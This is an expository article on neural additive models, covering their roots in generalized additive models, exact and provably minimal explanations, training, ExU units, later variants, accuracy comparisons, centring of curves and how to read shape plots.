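# Neural Additive Models and Exact Explanations

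## Additive models and the idea of an exact explanation

A neural additive model (NAM) predicts by adding up the outputs of several small neural networks, each of which reads a single feature of the input, such as a patient's age or an applicant's income. An ordinary neural network mixes its features together, so even its builders usually cannot tell how much one feature mattered to one prediction. In a NAM, each feature contributes a separate number to the sum, so people can plot what the model does with each feature. This structure also lets a program prove certain statements about a prediction that would take impossibly long to prove for an ordinary network.

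### Generalized additive models

The additive part of the idea is older than the neural part. Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, so one more year of age moves the prediction by the same amount at 20 as at 80. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each of these straight lines with a smooth curve that follows the data. Their model has the form

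g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features and E[y] is the expected outcome. The right-hand side, called the score, adds the features' contributions to an intercept β₀ that is the same for every case. Each fᵢ is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of feature i into that feature's contribution. The link function g translates between the scale of the outcome and the scale of the score. For a house price, g can leave the outcome unchanged, so the score is the predicted price. For a yes-or-no outcome, g has to convert a probability p, which lies between 0 and 1, to the scale of the score, which can take any value. Hastie and Tibshirani's example is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). A score of 0 then corresponds to a probability of one half, and a score of 2 to about 0.88. A classifier that outputs a class instead of a probability picks class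 1 whenever the score is zero or more.

*Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) credits the additive model itself to Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle, who suggested it in 1981. The link function, added in 1986, extended the curves from ordinary regression to yes-or-no outcomes. A similar step extended them to survival times.

Additive models were motivated less by readability than by the difficulty of smoothing over many features at once. A smoother estimates the outcome at a point by averaging over nearby cases, and with many features there are hardly any nearby cases. If cases are spread evenly, a neighbourhood spanning a tenth of the range of one feature holds a tenth of them, but one spanning a tenth of the range of each of ten features holds one in ten billion. Fitting one curve per feature avoids the problem, since each curve needs only cases that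 are close on one feature. The fitting procedure, backfitting, takes the features in turn. For each feature, it subtracts from the outcome whatever the other curves already account for and smooths the remainder against that feature. It keeps cycling through the features until the error stops falling. The 1986 paper turns to readability only after this, adding that the model "allows easier interpretations of the contributions of each variable".

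That remark became the main argument for additive models once they reached machine learning. No term combines two features, so a change in one feature moves the score by the same amount whatever the others are, and a single graph of fᵢ shows everything the model does with feature i. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, fitted such a model to 1,030 samples of concrete. The graphs showed strength rising almost linearly with cement but varying nonlinearly, in complicated ways, with water and age, which a linear model would have misrepresented. By "interpretable" they meant that users can understand the contribution of individual features, a definition that any model with one curve per feature comes close to satisfying automatically.

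The definition leaves some conditions unstated. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the architecture, notes that the features themselves have to mean something to the reader. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) adds that the curves should be few and smooth. Hastie and Tibshirani warned at the outset that when features depend on one another, different sets of curves can give the same fitted surface.

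Additive models lose some accuracy by leaving out interactions between features, though the loss looks modest for data that fit in a table. On the tasks Lou and colleagues tried, with the average error of a spline-based additive model set to 1, linear models had an error of 1.45, the best additive model 0.95, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and allow interactions, 0.84. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets with more features, though their lead shrank over the years. Many of the papers gave too little detail about their networks to judge how well they were built.

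Later versions mostly changed how the curves are built. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) traces the development from splines to GA²Ms, which add terms for pairs of features, then to Explainable Boosting Machines, which build their curves from decision trees, and then to NAMs, which use a small neural network for each curve.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

A medical project from the mid-1990s contributed a good deal to the case for readable models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above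 a random patient who survived). But a less accurate system that learned readable rules had found that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real in the records because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked. Using the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they dropped the networks and went ahead with logistic regression because they did not know what similar patterns the networks had learned.

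Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. It learned the same asthma pattern, but as a visible term that an expert could delete or redraw. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, so on these data making the model readable reduced accuracy little, if at all.

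Rudin (2018) generalised from this sort of experience in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that models for high-stakes decisions should be ones people can interpret in the first place. Post-hoc explanation instead leaves the opaque model unchanged and computes an account of its behaviour after training. This appeals because it works with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy. But Mumuni and Mumuni warn that the account may not follow the real basis of the prediction.

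LIME and SHAP are widely used post-hoc methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input, while SHAP credits each feature with a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature's value is added to each possible group of the others. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods assume the network behaves almost linearly around the input. Because of this assumption, and because practical versions work from samples, neither method can rule out a nearby input on which its explanation fails.

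Better sampling would not remove the difficulty entirely. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume that SHAP values are computed without sampling error and ask what a recipient learns from them. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might label other inputs. By this definition, SHAP is informative for decision trees of small depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Other popular methods are likewise informative for simple models but not for complex ones. The researchers conjecture that useful explanations for every input exist only when the model is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. The result applies to a recipient who knows only the model's general type, and someone who also knows a bound on its complexity can learn more. It also favours simplicity in general,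 and additivity is only one form of simplicity.

### Three meanings of "exact"

Writers on additive models use "exact" for three claims of very different strength. As an illustration, an invented loan model uses four features: income, debt, credit history and age. It approves an application when the score is zero or more. The intercept is 0, and one applicant's features contribute 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, so the score is 3 and the model approves the application.

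The weakest claim is that these contributions are the actual numbers the model adds to get the score, not approximations. Agarwal and colleagues mean this when they call the learned graphs "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". But the four contributions describe one applicant as she is, and don't show what would happen if her figures were slightly different.

A proof of sufficiency covers those other cases by showing that if certain features keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the rest vary within an agreed range. Suppose that within this range, changing income alone could lower the score by at most 4, debt by 3, credit history by 2 and age by 1. If income, debt and credit history stay fixed, the score cannot fall below 2, so approval is certain.

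Proving that no smaller set would do is a further step. Here, the guarantee does not need all three features. If only income and debt are fixed, the other two features can lower the score by at most 3 points, from 3 to 0, which is still an approval. If only one feature is fixed, the others could lower the score by 6 points or more, so no single feature is enough and the minimum is two. Both the three-feature set and the two-feature set have valid proofs of sufficiency, but the applicant learns that credit history was not needed only from the proof of minimality.

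The example gave the largest possible losses, but in a real NAM a program has to bound them. Reading them off a plot is unsafe because the curve can dip between the plotted points.

All three claims are about the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish checking predictions against outcomes from checking an explanation against the model, and argue that neither check shows whether the model works the way the world does. They write about post-hoc methods, but they grant that an explanation may be perfectly faithful, so their argument seems to apply to additive models too. The asthma term, for example, was exactly what the model computed, but it was wrong about asthma.

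### ReLU networks and hard questions

Proving a property of a NAM requires proving properties of the small networks inside it, which are usually ReLU networks. Each layer takes a list of numbers v and computes max(0, Wv + b), where the weights W and biases b are set by training and the maximum replaces every negative entry with zero. The result goes to the next layer; the last layer normally omits the maximum. Each unit is therefore either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its sum along unchanged. This makes the whole network a function with straight pieces that meet at corners. Thirty units allow up to 2³⁰ combinations of on and off, more than a billion. A verifier is a program that either proves a property of a network over a whole region of inputs or finds a counterexample. In the worst case, it may have to work through a great many of these combinations.

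Computer scientists grade such difficulties by class. A wedding with three tables and a list of guests who must not sit together gives the flavour. Anyone can check a proposed seating plan in minutes. Finding one is another matter, since every additional guest triples the number of possible plans. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions like this one, where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The other terms build on it:

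- A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP, which most computer scientists think impossible.
- coNP is the class of questions where a "no" is quick to check: does every plan seat two enemies together? One peaceful plan settles it.
- An NP oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in a single step.
- Σ₂ᴾ is the class of questions that ask for a choice that holds up against every response, such as whether the hosts can place ten guests so that no quarrel arises however the others seat themselves; checking a proposed choice may itself take an NP oracle.
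- #P is the class of counting problems, such as how many peaceful plans there are.

NP and coNP both lie inside Σ₂ᴾ, and most researchers believe #P is harder still. Hardness here means worst-case hardness, so particular instances can be easy.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is a coNP question, because a single input that keeps those features fixed but changes the prediction refutes it. Finding a smallest sufficient set has the same form as the ten-guest problem, since we must choose features to fix so that no variation of the rest changes the prediction. For neural networks in general this search is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes. An additive structure does not make every explanation easy to compute either. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) found that the difficulty depends on the kind of explanation,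 the kind of curve and the values the features can take, with some combinations easy and others #P-hard. Finding a smallest sufficient set takes fewer verifier runs for a NAM than known methods may need for an ordinary network, where the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. The method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, by Bassan and colleagues, first examines each small network separately and then needs a number of runs that grows only logarithmically with the number of features, although each run still involves solving an NP-hard problem.

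## How a neural additive model is built and trained

Agarwal and colleagues tried two designs for the small network that a NAM gives each feature. Later work mostly kept the one with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, which has 6,401 weights and biases. A model with 17 features therefore has about 109,000 parameters, compared with 18 for logistic regression. NAMs are larger than the generalized additive neural networks that William Potts proposed in 1999, and their training is automatic. Potts's networks typically had one to five hidden units per feature. After each fit, an analyst studied plots of the remaining error and decided whether to add or remove units. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this approach never produced accurate or scalable models.

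### Training all the curves together

Where backfitting takes the curves in turn, NAM training adjusts all the networks at once by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of cases (1,024 in the original work), computes the model's predictions and measures their error with a loss function. For a yes-or-no outcome y, coded as 1 or 0, and a predicted probability p, the loss is the cross-entropy

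ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For a numerical outcome, the loss is the squared error. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Additivity makes this calculation simple. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is p − y. Since the score is a sum, the derivative with respect to each contribution is also p − y. Suppose the model gives a 30% risk of death to a patient who died. The derivative is then 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for every network's output, so each output should rise for this patient. How far each output moves depends on that network's current weights and on the other patients in the batch. If two features usually rise and fall together, the data do not determine how the correction is divided between their networks, and the split depends partly on the initial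 weights.

Networks of this size can easily fit noise, so the full loss includes two penalties:

L = average over cases of [ ℓ + λ₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)² ] + λ₂ · (size of the weights)

The λ₁ term, the output penalty, penalizes every non-zero contribution, so a curve stays near zero unless moving it improves the fit to the data. The λ₂ term, weight decay, keeps the weights small. Agarwal and colleagues chose both strengths by trial on validation data held out from training. They used the same data to decide when to stop, after at most 1,000 passes through the training set.

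Two more safeguards randomly switch off parts of the model during training. Dropout switches off some hidden units at each step, so that no curve depends on only a few of them. Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks. If one of two correlated features is sometimes missing, the model does better by spreading their shared effect over both. The best feature dropout rate found in tuning was zero on four of the five datasets and 0.05 on the fifth, so most of the published curves were trained without it.

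Agarwal and colleagues also trained 20 NAMs on different random splits of the training data and combined their predictions. If the ensemble averages the scores, it is still a NAM, since each feature's curve is the mean of 20 curves. Averaging makes the predictions less variable, and disagreement among the 20 curves shows where the data don't determine a curve's shape. But the ensemble has 3,200 hidden units per feature instead of 160, and a verifier would have to analyze all of them.

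### Jagged curves and ExU units

Real data sometimes contain sudden jumps. In MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, the NAM's predicted risk of death drops at exactly 332 on a measure of how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood. Most patients never had this measured, and whoever prepared the data gave them the average value, 332. Doctors had often skipped the test because the patient seemed healthy in this respect, so the patients recorded at 332 really were at lower risk. If a model smooths over the drop, it predicts a little worse, and its users can't see that values were filled in.

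Agarwal and colleagues made an artificial dataset to test whether ordinary networks can follow such jumps. They took 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, drew a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for each, and generated 100 yes-or-no labels per point. The probabilities at neighbouring points are unrelated, so the fitted curve has to jump at nearly every point. After 10,000 passes, a network with 1,024 ReLU units in one hidden layer and a network with three hidden layers both still gave fairly smooth curves. Both were large enough to represent the jagged curve, so the problem was in training. It disappeared when each step used the whole dataset instead of a batch.

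Once a ReLU unit, max(0, wx + b), switches on, its output climbs without end at slope w. A jump within a narrow interval needs a very large w, which gradient descent reaches only through many small steps. It also needs other units that cancel the climb further along. Exp-centred (ExU) units address both problems:

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

The slope is now e^w, so a weight of only 4 gives a slope of about 55. Raising that weight by 0.1 makes the slope about 10% steeper, whereas the same step would take an ordinary unit's slope from 55 to 55.1. The function f is a ReLU capped at 1, so the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a slope of 55, it rises within a distance of 0.02, about the gap between neighbouring points in the artificial data. ExU units also need large starting weights, around 3 to 4, so that the curve is jagged from the start, and they failed too when given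 standard starting weights.

ExU networks fitted the artificial data much better, but memorising noise improves the fit on those data. The benefit on real data was small. ExU and ordinary units reached a similar AUC of about 0.829 on MIMIC-II, and ExU units raised the AUC from about 0.974 to 0.980 on a credit-card fraud dataset. Tuning led to ExU units for these two datasets and ordinary ReLU units for the other three. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, later tried both designs and found the ordinary 64-64-32 network best in most experiments. Jagged curves are also harder to read. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, plotted a NAM's curves for a lending dataset and found them so uneven that they questioned how interpretable the model was.

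The choice of unit matters less for verification than one might expect, because e^w is a fixed number once training ends. An ExU network is therefore piecewise linear, just as a ReLU network is.

### Accuracy

The original comparison covered deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II), fraud among 284,807 card transactions, house prices in California districts, and credit scores from the company FICO. For house prices and credit scores, the measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of the error, so lower is better.

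| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California housing (RMSE) | FICO score (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (many trees, interactions allowed) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
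| Full neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

Agarwal and colleagues describe the AUC here as the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for rare events, but the values look more like the ordinary AUC. For the fraud data, for example, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.977 for logistic regression, close to the 0.975 in the table.

NAMs performed better than linear models and single trees on all four datasets. They matched Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), with differences no larger than the variation between test folds. The performance lost to additivity varied a great deal. The full network's AUC on MIMIC-II was only 0.002 higher than the NAM's, while the NAM's error on California housing was 14% higher than the full network's.

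Later work on the California data suggests that better curve-fitting would not close this gap. Radenovic and colleagues measured an error of 0.572 for NAMs, Zhang and colleagues got 0.559 from their own additive model, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, got 0.550 from an EBM restricted to single features. The test splits differ, but all three errors lie between 0.55 and 0.58. When Koike let the EBM use pairs of features, its error fell to 0.462, so the restriction to one feature per curve seems to be what limits accuracy. The pattern is even clearer on bicycle rental data, where Zhang and colleagues measured errors of 99.6 for the NAM and 100.0 for the EBM, but 44.2 for a full network.

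Among one-feature models, NAMs are competitive without leading. In the 14 datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, the EBM did better than the NAM on eight and worse on six, mostly by small margins. Recent comparisons are less kind. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, tested NAMs on six datasets:

| Dataset (AUC) | NAM | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Full network |
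|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.900 | 0.854 | 0.924 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.645 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Credit risk | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.893 |
| Customer churn | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.754 |
| Heart disease | 0.546 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.874 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.668 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the NAM learned almost nothing about heart disease. The networks must have trained badly, a real risk with thousands of weights per feature. Additivity cannot explain the result, because logistic regression is also additive and a NAM's networks can imitate its straight lines. Thielmann, Kruse and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, found a similarly poor result on medical insurance bills, where the NAM's loss was 475 and the EBM's was 264. Better tuning might have fixed the problem in both cases,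 but a user with a small dataset should at least check the NAM against logistic regression.

Broader surveys favour additive models as a family more than NAMs in particular. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) evaluated the newer additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. According to the summary in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, seven of them were competitive with black-box models such as random forests and XGBoost across 20 datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best on numerical outcomes, while no method was consistently best at classification. Salvadé and Hillel (2026) report in *ParamBoost* that their additive model, which builds its curves by boosting cubic polynomials, consistently outperformed the best existing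 additive models. It also lets the modeller require that a curve only rise or only fall, which a standard NAM does not offer.

Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer a NAM to an EBM. A better reason is that NAMs are made of neural networks, so developers can train them on standard deep-learning hardware and combine them with other networks.

### Several outcomes in one model

For multitask learning, a NAM has several networks per feature, and each task uses its own weighted sum of their outputs. The tasks can share what they have in common, and each still has a single curve per feature to plot. Agarwal and colleagues first tested this on six artificial tasks that used the same curves for two features and differed in the third. With 2,500 training examples, the mean squared error was 1.083 for separate NAMs and 0.712 for the multitask NAM. Random noise in the outcomes accounts for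 about 0.69, so the multitask NAM's error was close to the lowest achievable. The multitask NAM did better in 119 of 120 trials.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained NAMs to predict which defendants would reoffend, using COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial score that informs bail, sentencing and parole decisions in the United States. In the ordinary NAM, the curve for race assigned a higher risk to Black defendants than to white or Asian defendants. A user can remove that term by setting it to zero. The researchers recommend leaving race in the data during training, because otherwise correlated features take over its effect and the bias becomes harder to remove. This helps only in part, because the data do not fully determine how to divide an effect among correlated features. Some of the racial difference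 may therefore appear in other curves even when race has its own.

For the multitask version, they treated men and women as separate tasks:

| Model (AUC) | Women | Men | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NAM | 0.716 | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Multitask NAM | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

These gains are smaller than the variation between test folds, which was 0.026 for women and 0.009 for men, so they could be chance. The women's and men's curves differed more. The seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men. The estimated risk was lower for Black women than for Black men, and higher for white and Hispanic women than for men of those groups. Men made up 81% of the data, and the ordinary NAM's curve for race had looked much like the men's. The women's curves are less certain because they are based on less data.

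A NAM can also be part of a larger model. Using records of more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients, Agarwal and colleagues had a NAM estimate, from each patient's characteristics, how much various treatments would lower the risk of death. A second model used those estimates to predict mortality, and they trained the NAM to reduce that model's errors. This works because gradients can pass through neural networks, but not through ordinary decision trees. The estimates are not evidence that a treatment works because, as the researchers note, NAMs are not causal models.

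### Smaller and steadier curves

A separate network for each feature becomes expensive when there are many features. The Neural Basis Model of Radenovic and colleagues instead trains one network with 100 outputs, h₁ to h₁₀₀, and mixes every shape function from these shared basis functions:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ,₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ,₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(xᵢ)

Only the coefficients a are specific to feature i. The shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each feature adds about 100 more, compared with about 6,400 per feature in a NAM. The two designs are the same size at roughly ten features. On the FICO data, with 39 features, the Neural Basis Model has 68,000 parameters and the NAM has 262,000. On a collection of news articles with 146,016 features, the Neural Basis Model has 18 million and the NAM has 984 million. In the researchers' own tests, the shared design was typically four to seven times faster,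 and it was slightly more accurate on every dataset where they ran both.

Neural Basis Models also produced more consistent curves than NAMs. Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on the California data from different random starts. The average standard deviation of the curves across runs was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for Neural Basis Models. NAM curves varied most where there were few cases, because each feature's network learns only from that feature, while the shared network in a Neural Basis Model learns from all the features at once.

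A Neural Basis Model has fewer parameters, but that would not make it easier to verify. Each of its curves is still a function of one feature, so the model is still additive. But checking a single curve requires checking the entire shared network, which has 512 hidden units, compared with 160 in a standard NAM network.

Zhang and colleagues went further and fixed almost everything in advance. Their GP-NAM builds each curve from about 100 cosine waves:

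fᵢ(xᵢ) = √(2/S) · Σₛ wᵢ,ₛ cos(zₛxᵢ/bᵢ + cₛ), with S = 100

This sum approximates a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for smooth curves. Training adjusts only the weights w; the frequencies z, offsets c and widths b are set beforehand. Since the score is linear in those weights, the training problem is convex. It has no false minima, and the result does not depend on the starting point. On the FICO data, the model has 3,901 parameters. On a lending dataset, one pass through the data took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 5.5 seconds for a NAM on a graphics processor. Across the 14 datasets, its accuracy was similar to that of the other additive models. However, a cosine has no straight pieces, so a verifier that handles only ReLU networks could not check these curves directly.

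### Fewer features

Sparse NAMs use only some of the features, so a reader has fewer curves to study. In Ledent and Liu's SparXnet, the user chooses the number of networks, K, and training determines which feature each one takes as input. At first, each network takes a weighted average of all the features. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Gradually lowering a "temperature" setting during training pushes the largest weight towards 1 and the others towards 0. Ledent and Liu prove that, up to smaller factors, the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to K but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

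In their six-dataset comparison, SparXnet reached an AUC of 0.989 on breast cancer and 0.853 on heart disease, where the NAM had failed. Both models add up one-feature curves, so this supports the view that the NAM's problem was its training. SparXnet ranked in the top three on five datasets and fourth on heart disease. Its weakness is that the shares do not always reach 0 and 1. A network whose input is still a mixture of features has no curve for any one of them, and a proof that treats features separately would not apply to it.

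*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar selection layer but finishes by assigning each network the single feature with the largest weight. The aim is mainly speed. Ordinary NAMs and Neural Basis Models slow down beyond about 1,000 features, while a version with a fixed number of networks kept its speed with up to 50,000.

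### Predicting a whole distribution

An ordinary NAM for a numerical outcome predicts only an average, so it can give two districts the same expected house price even if prices in one are far less predictable. Thielmann and colleagues extended NAMs to predict every parameter of a probability distribution. With a normal distribution, one sum of curves gives the mean μ, and another, passed through a function that keeps the result positive, gives the standard deviation σ. Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes. Each feature can have separate networks for μ and σ or one network with two outputs.

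On the California data, the curves showed that prices vary more where incomes are higher. The two-output design had a loss of 2,329, against 4,251 for an ordinary NAM, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit because an ordinary NAM doesn't estimate σ. Thielmann and colleagues instead used the standard deviation of all house prices, which is larger than the spread that remains after the model's prediction. Models that estimate their own σ make a fairer comparison. The classical additive version had a loss of 3,512 and an unrestricted neural network had 2,681, though the network's results varied widely. The user still has to choose the type of distribution, and a poor choice can distort the results.

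### Variants that loosen the one-feature rule

Several designs from 2026 accept some loss of separation between features in return for accuracy. In *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) put a trainable linear step in front of the networks, so each network reads a weighted combination of features. A plain NAM cannot represent a product such as x₁x₂, however large its networks are. With enough combinations, the projected version can approximate any continuous function, but it may need many. For M combinations, N features and a function with s continuous derivatives, the error bound is proportional to M^(−s/(N−1)). With 11 features and two derivatives, halving the bound takes 32 times as many combinations.

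*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes a model that gives each feature several networks and weights them according to the context. A penalty on the differences between those networks keeps the model closer to a plain additive one. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead gives a feature different curves in different regions of the data. It fits those curves with an EBM and uses a NAM only as a baseline.

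## How a prediction splits into per-feature contributions

A trained NAM scores an input by adding the features' contributions to the intercept:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, this one score determines the class. With more than two, the model computes one score per class, each with its own intercept and curves, and picks the class with the highest score.

As an example, suppose a bank uses a NAM with five features to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The intercept is 0.5, and one applicant has these contributions:

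| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 41 | 0.4 |
| Income | 52,000 | 1.2 |
| Length of credit history | 14 years | 1.9 |
| Existing debt | 18,000 | −0.5 |
| Recent credit applications | 3 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 2.5, and adding the intercept gives a score of 3.0. The score is above zero, so the model outputs class 1 and the bank approves the loan.

### Centring the curves

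The data do not determine how high each curve sits. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that adding a constant to one shape function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Training could just as well have given this applicant 3.2 for income and −0.1 for credit history. Her score would still be 3.0, but her long credit history would seem to count slightly against her.

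Centring removes this ambiguity. For each feature, the developer averages the curve's output over the training data, subtracts that average mᵢ from the curve and adds it to the intercept:

fᵢ(xᵢ) → fᵢ(xᵢ) − mᵢ  and  β₀ → β₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Suppose the uncentred income curve averages 2.0 over past applicants, the credit history curve averages −2.0, and the others already average zero. Centring subtracts each curve's average, so the income contribution falls from 3.2 to 1.2 and the credit history contribution rises from −0.1 to 1.9. The intercept stays at 0.5 because the two shifts cancel.

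A centred contribution therefore measures a feature's effect relative to its average over the training data. The applicant's debt puts her score 0.5 below what it would be if debt contributed its average amount. A contribution of zero means her value has an average effect, though the model may still depend heavily on that feature for other people. If the bank centred the same model on wealthier customers, her income contribution would fall and the intercept would rise by the same amount.

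Centring also makes the intercept interpretable, because it should be close to the average outcome when the score is the prediction. *EBM Internals*, part of the documentation for the open-source EBM library InterpretML, gives an example with outcomes of 450, 550 and 350 and an intercept of 450. Agarwal and colleagues note that a user can also delete a centred curve without biasing the predictions up or down overall. However, centring settles only the constants. When features are correlated, curves with different shapes can still give nearly the same predictions.

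### Contributions add in log-odds

To convert the score into a probability, the model applies the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The applicant's score of 3.0 gives a 95.3% probability of repayment, or odds of about 20 to 1. Because the score is the logarithm of the odds, adding a contribution to the score multiplies the odds. Her credit history multiplies the odds by e^1.9, or about 6.7, whatever her other features are. Her debt multiplies them by 0.61.

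A feature does not change the probability by a fixed amount. The intercept alone gives a probability of 62.2%. Adding credit history first raises it to 91.7%, a gain of 29 percentage points. Adding it last raises it from 75.0% to 95.3%, a gain of 20 points. For someone whose other features already give a score of 6, credit history's same 1.9 contribution to the score would raise the probability by only 0.2 points. The separate effects also don't sum to the combined effect. Measured one at a time from the intercept, the five features change the probability by a total of 36.1 points, while together they change it by 33.0.

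The 62.2% is the probability of repayment at the average score. This generally differs from the average probability across applicants, so it can't be read as the average repayment rate. If half of all applicants scored 4 and half scored 0, the probability at the average score of 2 would be 88%, but the average probability would be 74%.

### More than two classes

With several classes, the model usually converts the scores F₁ to F_K into probabilities with a softmax:

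P(class k) = e^(F_k) / (e^(F₁) + … + e^(F_K))

Centring does not make the curves of a multiclass additive model unique. In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) show that adding the same function of a feature to that feature's curve in every class leaves the predictions unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. They drew six versions of a model with three classes and one feature. All three curves rose in one version, fell in another and oscillated in a third. All six versions made identical predictions, with the probability of the first class rising and those of the other two falling.

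Their remedy is to choose the added function so that each class's curve rises where the logarithm of that class's probability rises on average, and falls where it falls. If several functions do this, the method picks the one that makes the curves smoothest. They tested it on nearly four million US births from 2011, with 12 classes: survival, ten specific causes of death, and all other causes. In the conventional plot, which fixes the survival curve at zero, the curves for all 11 death classes fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk hardly differed by cause. The adjusted plot showed that the smallest babies were more likely to die of respiratory distress but less likely to die in accidents, and that the risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1,500 grams.

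The adjusted curves still describe only an average. A class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes, and therefore on all the features, so the probability of one cause can fall for a particular baby even where that cause's curve rises. The difference between two classes' curves is more dependable, because the adjustment adds the same function to both and that function cancels out. This difference is the feature's contribution to the log-odds of one class against the other.

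### Reading a shape plot

A shape plot has a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. Agarwal and colleagues draw a thin blue line for each model in an ensemble and shade the background pink, darker where there are more training cases. The curve is most trustworthy where the lines are close together and the shading is dark.

The shading is most useful when a curve has an unexpected shape. In the NAM trained on FICO data, the predicted credit score rises as people use up to about 10% of their credit limit, and falls as they use more. The researchers trust that the initial rise isn't noise because most applicants are in that range and the models in the ensemble agree.

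Readers also look for jumps. In the pneumonia model discussed earlier, the risk of death is flat from age 18 to 50, rises slowly until 67 and then quickly until 90, with small jumps at 67 and 85. Health should not change abruptly from one birthday to the next. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that a jump like the one at 67, soon after the usual retirement age, may reflect something the data do not record.

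Bilirubin is a breakdown product of red blood cells, and high levels are a bad sign. In the intensive-care data, the NAM's predicted risk rises above a bilirubin level of 15 to 20 but drops again above 50. People with medical knowledge thought the drop was probably due to the dialysis and other effective treatment those patients receive. Agarwal and colleagues had no explanation for another dip near 35. The NAM also predicts a lower risk for patients with AIDS than for other patients. Doctors thought this was probably right, because AIDS is more treatable than many other reasons for being in intensive care.

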